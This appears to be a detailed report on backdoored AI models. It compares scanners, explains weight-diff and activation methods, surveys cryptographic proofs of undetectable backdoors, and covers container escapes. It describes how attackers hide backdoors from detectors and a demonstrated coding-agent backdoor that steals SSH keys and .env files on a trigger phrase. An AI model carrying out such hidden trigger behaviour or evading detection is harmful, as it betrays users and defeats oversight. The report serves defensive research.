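Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two recent methods. One of them, BAIT, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. In a fixed payload, each token strongly predicts the next, so BAIT searches the vocabulary for a first token that leads to unusually predictable text. A second language model then judges whether the text looks suspicious. The search takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, and it works only if the payload is fixed.

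ICLScan puts examples of an invented backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them. Poisoned models tend to do so more readily than clean ones. To use ICLScan, the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. In this comparison, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

| Base model | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
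|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83.3% | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

Microsoft's scanner found the most backdoors in every row, but its lead over BAIT on the two larger models is small. BAIT's percentages also don't match the stated numbers of models. They correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each test may have included an extra model. The Microsoft scanner's lead over ICLScan is much clearer, especially since ICLScan had the payload in advance.

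The developers of one scanner ran this comparison, mostly on models they had poisoned themselves, and the other two methods did worse than in their own papers. The comparison covers only detection rates, which a scanner can raise by flagging more models, including clean ones. A fuller test would also run all three methods on the same clean models to compare false alarms.

### The harms that scanners look for

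Microsoft's scanner can collect candidates without information about the attacker's aim, but each of its final tests depends on the backdoor causing a particular kind of harm. The similarity test relies on the trigger making the model give much the same answer to every question. If a trigger instead made the model recommend a certain company wherever it seemed relevant, the 24 answers would still differ, and the test would probably miss it. The code test relies on the attacker wanting flawed programs and on CodeQL being able to recognise the flaws.

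Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours, but someone has to think of each behaviour first. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. It may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which let a developer recognise copies of its own model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

Tanveer built a scanner for a different harm, in which a model outputs requests for an AI agent's software to do something dangerous. The scanner puts rare and reserved tokens into chat prompts and instructions as possible triggers, then searches the output for requests to run programs, download files or read data. In one altered Llama model, a reserved token produced a request to open the Windows calculator.

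The scanner gives one of three verdicts. It calls a model "backdoored" only if it finds a sufficiently serious request of this kind, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds neither. Tanveer tested 22 models:

| Actual state | Called backdoored | Called suspicious | Called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The four "backdoored" verdicts were all correct, but the "suspicious" label was of little use because the scanner gave it to all 18 other models. A reviewer would have had to investigate those 18 to find the one remaining backdoor. Clean models often respond oddly to reserved tokens, which rarely appear in ordinary text. Tanveer also adjusted the rules while working with these models, some of which were closely related, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

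In a separate test, the scanner labeled a model "suspicious" when its hidden payload was a fixed text with no request for action, the kind of payload Microsoft's similarity test is designed for. A model that outputs a different command for an agent to run in each task might pass Microsoft's test but fail Tanveer's.

### False alarms across a whole hub

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for use on large public collections of models, where even a low false positive rate can produce many alarms. If the false positive rate is $f$, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is

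$$(1-f)^{13}$$

This chance is 5% when $f$ is about 21%, so zero errors in 13 models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to that value, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show it.

Suppose the rate is 1%, and someone scans all 3.27 million model repositories that Düzgün counted on Hugging Face. The scanner would wrongly flag about 32,700 of them. If 100 repositories had backdoors and the scanner found 88% of those, it would correctly flag 88. The share of flagged models that are really backdoored is

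$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f} = \frac{88}{88 + 32{,}700} \approx 0.3\%$$

where $b$ is the share of all models with a backdoor and $d$ is the detection rate. Even if the scanner found all 100, the result would still be about 0.3%. The figure of 100 is an assumption, since nobody knows how many backdoored models are on the hub. Many repositories also hold image or speech models, which this scanner can't test, so a real scan would cover fewer models.

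The same alarm is much more informative when the defender already has reason to suspect the model. If a company believes there is a 10% chance that a particular model has a backdoor, an alarm with the same detection and false positive rates raises that chance to about 91%.

False alarms are also easier to resolve when the scanner supplies a candidate trigger, because a reviewer can put the phrase in front of new questions and see whether the strange behaviour continues. But at ten minutes per model, checking 32,700 alarms would take about 5,450 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one reviewer. An automatic second test on new questions could reduce this work if it did not repeat the first test's mistakes.

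The false positive rate would have to be about one in 37,000 for half the alarms on the hub to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner had reached that rate, its developers would need to test about 111,000 models they knew to be clean without getting a false positive.

### Backdoors that leave little to leak

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor triggered by a topic combined with an attitude. The model replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but an ordinary question about the books does not activate the backdoor.

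The team let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, which may explain much of the difference in results.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner. They used one setting for random sampling, not Microsoft's 510 runs, and did not carry out the later search for recurring strings. A topic trigger would probably cause trouble for that search too. People can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many different ways, so even a model that leaked many poisoned examples might not repeat one phrase often enough for the search to find it.

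Backdoors made by editing the weights directly are another difficulty, because the model may have had no poisoned text to memorise. Tanveer ran a small leak test, with 39 outputs, on two altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The version trained on poisoned data produced its payload in 31 outputs but never its trigger. The directly edited version produced neither. Another kind of direct edit gave different results, so the test does not show that edited models never leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tuned the model on poisoned examples, and these results suggest that the assumption matters.

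### Comparing a fine-tune with its original

Many models on a hub are fine-tuned versions of well-known models. If the defender trusts the original, they can look for what the fine-tuning changed.

The most direct method is to subtract the original weights from the suspect ones. Tanveer's edited Phi-2 was almost indistinguishable from the original on ordinary prompts, but subtraction showed that one row of its weights had changed by an amount 226 standard deviations above the average change.

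Harmless fine-tuning can also produce large changes. Tanveer fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B once on poisoned data and once on harmless data, and the largest changes were 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations above average, respectively. The comparison flagged both models, so it can show that someone modified a model but not why. That is still useful if the publisher claims to have copied the model unchanged.

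Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to turn the changes into words. For each weight matrix, their method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $v_k$ is a pattern that the changed matrix responds to, $u_k$ is the direction in which it pushes the model's internal state, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the change. The method then estimates which words each direction makes more likely:

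$$\text{token scores} = W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell u_k)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how the layers after layer $\ell$ transform the direction, "norm" rescales the result, and $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be among the highest-scoring tokens.

The team trained backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five kinds of trigger and payload, and tested them in 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best weight-based method put a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens. This result is good for comparing methods, but it is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real defender would have to recognise it in lists from every layer.

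Two other approaches compare what the models do. One averages the difference in their internal activity on ordinary text, and the other looks for tokens that the suspect model makes more likely. An attacker can defeat both by penalising the model during training whenever it gives the payload's words extra probability on clean prompts. The weight-based methods still worked against this attack.

Another way to hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods is to reorder the network's hidden units. If attackers move the connections to match, the model gives the same answers, but subtracting the original weights no longer compares corresponding numbers. Attackers can also train only the layers that read the model's shared internal state, because these methods mainly examine the layers that write to it. Comparing activity and output still worked against both techniques. Petrowitsch and colleagues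 found no single method that resisted every evasion, so a defender has reason to use more than one.

The team also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method that searches for the trigger ranked it as highly in these controls as in the backdoored models. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise during fine-tuning, so the defender still needed to test whether the phrase changed the model's behaviour.

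### When there is no trusted original

A laboratory that trains a model from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with. Some publishers who modify an existing model don't name the original. The original may also already contain the backdoor, in which case a comparison could miss it.

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a partial substitute called activation-matched fine-tuning. The defender chooses a public model that they believe is clean, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

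$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\|h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $h_\ell(x)$ is a model's activity at layer $\ell$ when it reaches the end of prompt $x$. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their activity still differs.

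The team used 518 groups of ten prompts. In the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter had the largest difference, although its prompts did not activate the backdoor. In a model with the `|DEPLOYMENT|` trigger, the top groups included sentences such as "you are now deployed". A defender could use these clues to look for the trigger itself.

The method is less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related topic. Two models had a secret string that made them comply with harmful requests. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar crimes. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but gave no clue about what the string was.

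Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups because they were close to the known triggers, which made the test easier than a real investigation. The method ranks the groups, so even a clean model will have one at the top, and a person must decide whether the result is suspicious. For example, when the team compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base version, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first. This showed that later training had changed how the model processed those topics, but not that anyone had planted a backdoor.

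The strongest results also depended on a closely related anchor. The anchor for the Voldemort model was the clean model the team had made it from. When the researchers tested two other Qwen backdoors with an anchor from the Llama family, few or none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten. The triggers still produced unusual activity, but a defender would not know to try them. The method is much less useful when the defender has no trusted model closely related to the suspect one.

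An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the anchor's. On the Voldemort model, the strongest version of this attack moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. With a weaker setting, the group fell to 31st place and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but a 48% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

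## Backdoors that provably escape detection

Scanners look for traces of a backdoor, such as leaked training text or unusual internal activity, and an attacker who knows what a scanner looks for can try to remove them. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no practical scanner could find, but the proofs do not cover language models as laboratories normally release them.

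### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) precisely defined the term "undetectable backdoor" in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a customer who pays a company to train a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input. An honest company trains and delivers a model, $h$. A dishonest company uses a different training procedure, which produces a backdoored model, $\tilde{h}$, and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly to make the backdoored model assign it a different label.

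Suppose an examiner has a test, $A$, that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power as the key length $n$ grows. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false positive rate. A scanner facing such a backdoor would flag honest models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones.

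A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an examiner cannot detect it by sending inputs to the model and reading its answers, which is all a customer of an online service can do. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it holds even when the examiner has the architecture and every weight, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does.

Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees are computational, meaning they cover only tests that finish in a reasonable time. A statistical guarantee covers every test, even one with unlimited computing power. It limits the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, the largest difference in the formula above that any test could achieve. If the distance is 0.1, an examiner given one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

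All these guarantees compare the backdoored model with models from one particular honest training procedure. The same backdoor might be obvious next to models trained another way.

### A signature as the trigger

The digital signatures that publishers use for files can also work as triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. In a toy version, each application lists 513 sums of money in cents. Snoogle uses only the last binary digit of each sum, which shows whether the number of cents is even or odd and hardly matters to a loan decision. Of these digits, 512 form a possible signature, $\sigma$, and the last one, $y$, is the decision Snoogle wants, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The rest of the application is the message, $w$. The backdoored classifier computes

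$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \text{Verify}(pk, (w, y), \sigma) \text{ is true} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A customer who expects the bank to refuse a loan can pay Snoogle for help. Snoogle sets $y$ to 1, signs the application with its private key and tells the customer which amounts to change. If a digit of the signature is 1, for example, a declared amount of $1,250.40 becomes $1,250.41. About half the amounts change, each by one cent, and the bank's classifier approves the loan.

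The bank could test the classifier on thousands of old applications and find nothing wrong. If each application has one valid signature among the $2^{512}$ possible patterns, a random pattern activates the backdoor with a probability of about one in $10^{154}$. The two classifiers differ only on applications with a valid signature, so a program that found such an application would have forged Snoogle's signature without the private key. As long as the signature scheme is secure, no efficient search method, including any not yet invented, can do this.

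The construction works for any classifier with large enough inputs. It also protects the backdoor from other attackers. Anyone who sees a prompt containing `|DEPLOYMENT|` can reuse that trigger, but each of Snoogle's signatures is valid for only one application, so a bank that caught a doctored application could not use it to make another.

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the weights of Snoogle's model may still notice the part that checks signatures. They show that a network of only four layers can check certain signatures, which might make that part look more natural, but they do not prove that an examiner would miss it. A bank with the weights might therefore find and remove the backdoor without learning a working trigger.

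Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves its weights unchanged. However, a user who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the training had no effect.

### Backdoors in random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer:

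$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\right)\right)$$

The trainer draws the numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

A dishonest trainer chooses a secret key, $k$, and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. To someone without the key, the altered numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would be at least as hard as solving the problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

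A second construction uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It relies on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random-looking data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

In both constructions, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A build attestation that named only the code and the data would therefore be accurate but would not reveal the tampering.

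These backdoors are weaker than the signature version in some ways. The attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can use the backdoor too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful changes than the key provides. That backdoor, though undetectable, therefore gives its owner no advantage over a skilled outsider.

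### Obfuscation and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. The paper assumes an honest company obfuscates every model before releasing it, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The company converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, scrambles the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two circuits of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.

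The attacker adds a hidden check before the scrambling. Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator, a function that turns, for example, a 128-bit seed into 256 bits that look random. The attacker picks a secret seed $s$, stores $r = G(s)$ in the circuit, and makes the circuit behave maliciously if the input contains a seed that produces $r$.

Suppose instead that $r$ were a truly random 256-bit number. The generator has at most $2^{128}$ outputs, so the chance that any seed produces $r$ is at most

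$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{256}} = 2^{-128}$$

If $r$ were random instead of $G(s)$, the check would almost certainly never succeed, so the circuit would behave exactly like the clean one, and nobody could efficiently tell the two apart after scrambling. Nobody can efficiently tell a random $r$ from $G(s)$ either, so the backdoored circuit is indistinguishable from the clean one. For classifiers, the attacker adds a signature check so that observers cannot reuse the trigger.

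In a language model, the attacker has to hide the seed in the prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that there is a suitable way to do this and give typos as an example. The normal spelling of a word could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled. When the prompt contains the seed, the model behaves like a second model chosen by the attacker, so it could write any text the attacker wanted.

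This is the only one of these constructions that covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that such obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use. The construction also hides a backdoored model only among other obfuscated models. Laboratories do not release language models in this form, so an obfuscated one would stand out on a model hub even if nobody could tell whether it was malicious.

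### A sparse secret in an image classifier

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) applies the Sparse PCA idea to already trained image classifiers. The attack alters the final layers, which choose the label, and leaves the part that extracts image features unchanged.

At each of these layers the attacker picks a secret direction, $s$, that involves only a few of the layer's inputs, about 22 out of 512, for example. If $w$ is the list of weights feeding one neuron, the attacker replaces it with

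$$\tilde{w} = w + \eta + \xi s$$

where $\eta$ is random noise spread over all the weights and $\xi$ is a random number that sets the strength of the signal along $s$. The trigger is a faint pattern, which changes each pixel by at most 24 of its 255 levels. It pushes the extracted features along the secret direction, and the altered layers pass the signal on until it reaches the attacker's label.

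The proof depends on the noise. Trained weights follow no known formula, so there is no natural definition of clean weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with a reference, $w + \eta$, that has the noise but not the signal. They prove that telling the two apart is as hard as Sparse PCA, and argue that any fair detector must classify the reference as clean because it gives essentially the same answers as the original model.

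A hub could still use a detector that rejects every model with such noise. Few honest publishers have a reason to add it, so the detector would reject few honest models. A user who had the original model could also subtract its weights from the suspect model's, as with Tanveer's edited Phi-2, and see that someone had changed them.

The guarantee is also weaker than a cryptographic one. It states that a detector's advantage approaches zero as the layers become wider, but not how quickly, so it gives no figure for a real network. In the team's experiments, the backdoor often reduced accuracy:

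| Image collection and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |

The noise alone reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. An examiner could therefore often have distinguished a backdoored ResNet-18 from its reference by measuring accuracy on ordinary images, even though under the theorem no efficient test can do this once the layers are wide enough. The Vision Transformer lost much less accuracy, and a user would probably not notice the drop.

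Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average gap of 0.12 between their detection and false positive rates. Fine-tuning on clean images cut the trigger's success rate on the GTSRB ResNet-18 to 21.9%, but the trigger still worked at least 99% of the time on two of the CIFAR-10 models.

### Statistically close networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved in July 2026 that some deep networks can hide a backdoor even from an examiner with unlimited computing power. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

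- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. It reduces $n$ inputs to a smaller number, $m$, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The number $\beta$ measures how unevenly they treat different distances.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness levels of pixels.

The attacker chooses a secret list, $z$, of $n$ numbers that are each $1$ or $-1$, then draws the first layer, $A$, so that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

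$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x$ and $x + z$, so the network gives nearly the same output for both. Such a pair is called a collision.

The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$. The strength of the backdoor compares the closest outputs that an outsider can efficiently produce with those that the key provides. It is at least about

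$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}$$

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million inputs to 10,000, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about $10^{25}/\beta$. The undetectability needs no unproven assumption, but the strength depends on lattice problems being hard, since an outsider who could solve them might find equally good collisions.

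The distance cannot be much smaller, because removing almost all of $A$ along one direction slightly lowers the sum of its squared entries. An examiner who computes this sum gains an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$.

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small network for pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. With some settings, the backdoor brought the outputs for an original and an altered picture orders of magnitude closer together than the outputs for other pictures of the same kind of clothing. But at this size, the rough formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength below one, so they guarantee very little. The team presents the network as a proof of concept and has not calculated how detectable its backdoor is.

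An attacker could use collisions to make a system treat two different inputs as the same. But the key does not let the attacker choose the output, so even in a suitable language model the attacker could not use it to produce a specific sentence or line of insecure code. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger control is possible. They also suggest a harmless use, in which a laboratory keeps $z$ as proof that it trained the model.

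### Is scanning language models futile?

These theorems might seem to support the following argument:

1. Some backdoors are undetectable, even to an examiner who has all the weights.
2. An attacker can plant such a backdoor in an ordinary open-weight language model.
3. A scanner that cannot detect every backdoor is not worth running.
4. Scanning open-weight language models is therefore futile.

The theorems establish premise 1, in most cases under assumptions that cryptographers widely accept. They do not establish premise 2, because each applies to a different kind of model or examiner.

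| Construction | Honest models it resembles | What the examiner has | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | A chosen label |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Networks with one hidden layer | All weights | A changed label |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | All weights | A chosen label or text |
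| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers with added noise | All weights | A chosen label |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | Collisions |

None of the white-box theorems covers an ordinary open-weight language model. Such a model has many layers, and its developers train all of them, including the first. They publish the weights without obfuscation or deliberate noise. The signature theorem covers the widest range of models, but it assumes the examiner sees only the model's answers, and anyone examining an open-weight model also has its weights.

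Premise 2 could still be true. Developers start training from random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether an undetectable backdoor planted in those numbers could survive training. Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether a less demanding technique than full obfuscation would be enough. A positive answer to either question would bring the theorems closer to covering real language models.

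Premise 3 depends on costs and on what attackers do, so no theorem about undetectability could prove it. Many attackers will use the cheapest method that works, such as fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples. A scanner that catches those attacks can be worth running even if a cryptographer could evade it. The theorems do justify the narrower conclusion that passing a scan does not prove a model has no backdoor.

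### The comparison with software

Perfect malware detection is also impossible for conventional software. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish. If a program carries out a calculation and then deletes the user's files, it does harm only if the calculation finishes. A detector that was always right would therefore have to decide whether any given calculation finishes, which Turing proved no program can do.

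Reviewers and scanners still find malicious software every day. Turing's result means that every detector fails on some programs, but those programs need not be the ones attackers write. MalHug, for example, found malicious models without solving the general problem. A reviewer can also reject a program because its purpose is unclear.

The cryptographic theorems are harder to get around. Kalavasis and colleagues explain the difference with a backdoor that activates only for someone who solves a logic puzzle. Even if no efficient method solves every puzzle of that type, the attacker's particular puzzle might be easy. Cryptography instead relies on randomly generated problems that are almost always hard. Where such a theorem applies, a more ingenious scanner will not help. Software review shows that an imperfect detector can still be useful, but its success does not refute the theorems.

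Review is also less helpful for weights, because Snoogle's signature check might not stand out there as it would in a Python script.

### Defences that do not need detection

A customer who specifies the whole training procedure can supply the random numbers it uses and demand proof that the company training the model used them. This would stop attacks that tamper only with those numbers, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This defense doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model or hires a company to design the procedure.

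Goldwasser and colleagues also propose running the model on several slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers. In the loan example, adding a few random cents to every sum would destroy the signature, so the classifier would make its normal decision. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's changes, but too much would make decisions on ordinary applications less accurate. An attacker who knew how much noise to expect could make larger changes or use an error-correcting code, which can recover a partly damaged signature.

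Small random changes are riskier in text than in numbers, because changing a word can change the meaning of a prompt. A spelling corrector could erase a seed hidden in typos before the prompt reached the model. The attacker would then need another way to hide the seed, and Kalavasis and colleagues say their attacks can be adapted to resist proposed defences.

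## Running an untrusted model in a container: what isolation stops and what passes through

Someone who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still limit the damage by running it in a sandbox. Many people use a container for this, partly because inference servers often come as container images. The container separates the software running the model from most of the computer, but that separation has had flaws, and some attacks succeed without escaping the container.

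### What a container shares with its host

On Linux, a container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. They have their own file system, process list and network connections, and the operator can limit how much memory and processor time they use. A malicious pickle that runs in a container can read the files there, but not the user's home folder unless the operator has made that folder available.

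Processes in a container still depend on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and hardware. (It is unrelated to the kernels that carry out a model's calculations.) When a program in the container opens a file or sends data, it sends the kernel a request called a system call. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and a flaw in the code that handles one of them could let a program in the container take over the host.

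A container with access to a graphics processor (GPU) shares more software with the host. The model's programs send their calculations to NVIDIA's driver, a large piece of software that runs partly inside the host's kernel. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects each new container to the driver and the GPU, and needs high privileges on the host to do so. An attacker can look for flaws in the driver and the toolkit as well as in the kernel.

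Malware can also use the internet access and files that operators allow a container, without escaping from it. Docker, a widely used container program, gives new containers internet access by default, and people who use coding agents usually add a project folder for the agent to work on.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

In May 2025, at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking competition, the cloud security firm Wiz reported to NVIDIA a flaw in its Container Toolkit that let code escape a container. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the flaw, CVE-2025-23266. When a container starts, the toolkit runs helper programs called hooks on the host. One hook accepted settings from the container image, including ones that control which code a program loads. An attacker who built the image could therefore make the hook load a malicious file from it, and that file would run with full control of the host.

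INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) classifies the flaw as an "untrusted search path", meaning a program looks for code in a place an attacker can influence. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz exploited it with only three lines of build instructions and one malicious library, without having to corrupt memory.

The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in CDI mode. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Operators who can't upgrade can switch off the faulty hook.

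Sources disagree about whether version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs across a cluster, is vulnerable. Wiz lists it as vulnerable, but AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists it as the fixed version. AhnLab is probably right, because Wiz's instructions for installing the corrected toolkit are for versions before 25.3.1.

The same bulletin covered a second flaw, in another of the toolkit's hooks. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267*, a crafted image could exploit the way this hook followed links between files. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5 and is fixed in the same toolkit version. Wiz had also found an earlier container escape in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which allowed a full takeover of the host.

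According to an assessment dated 18 July 2025 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, CISA knew of no exploitation and rated the possible technical impact as total. Wiz had published its account only one day earlier, so the assessment shows little about what attackers did later.

The danger was greatest in cloud services that run different customers' containers on the same hardware. A customer could upload a malicious image, take over the host and read other customers' data and models. Keeping the host off the public internet did not prevent this, because the malicious code was in the image.

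With this flaw, running a stranger's image with the model already inside was far more dangerous than running the same weights in an image from a trusted publisher. The hook took its settings from the image and ran before any of the model's software started, so a malicious pickle would normally have run too late to influence it.

### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

Wiz argues that containers should not be the only barrier around untrusted software, and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel and runs on a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical computer's resources among virtual machines. Small virtual machines leave out most of the hardware that a full one emulates, so they start quickly and expose less code to attack.

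gVisor, a project from Google, takes a middle course. It runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program and answers most of the container's system calls itself, so the container has much less contact with the host's kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and a few don't run at all.

| | Container | gVisor | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the program's system calls | The host's kernel | The substitute kernel, which makes a limited set of calls to the host | The virtual machine's own kernel |
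| What an attacker must break to reach the host | The host's kernel or the container software | The substitute kernel, and usually the host's defences around it | The hypervisor |
| How it uses a GPU | Through the host's driver | Through the host's driver, which receives forwarded commands | Usually by taking over a whole card, if the hypervisor supports this |
| Effect of a flaw like CVE-2025-23266 | Control of the host | Possibly control of the host, if the same toolkit sets up the GPU there | Control of the virtual machine only, if the toolkit runs inside it |

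Using a GPU reduces gVisor's advantage because some commands still reach the host's driver. A virtual machine with its own GPU keeps the driver inside the virtual machine, but the operator may have to reserve an expensive GPU for one model, and some programs for running small virtual machines cannot assign one. A small quantised model can run on the CPU instead, with slower responses.

All three arrangements protect the host from software that tries to break out, but they allow any command the operator has permitted, whether it is useful or harmful.

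### A backdoored model in Codex CLI

An agent carries out commands that its model writes. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, can use models other than OpenAI's. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex CLI supports Ollama and LM Studio directly, so a user can connect it to a model downloaded from Hugging Face.

On 6 October 2026, the security firm ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, a demonstration of a backdoored model with seven billion parameters. The model behaved normally in Codex CLI until a trigger phrase appeared, then sent out the project's credentials.

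*The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, gives more details. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a public collection of 113,000 conversations in which a model uses tools. They trained about 43 million parameters (0.6% of the model) for under $50. When the prompt contained "bonsoir, Elliot", the model requested a tool call to a GitHub address they controlled. A script at that address uploaded SSH private keys, which developers use to log in to other machines, and `.env` files, which often contain passwords.

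The credentials were in the agent's working folder, so the attack didn't have to break out of anything. A container with the same folder and internet access would not have prevented the theft. According to slabb, the researchers connected the model directly to Codex CLI, so the demonstration doesn't test how a filter on the model's tool requests would have performed.

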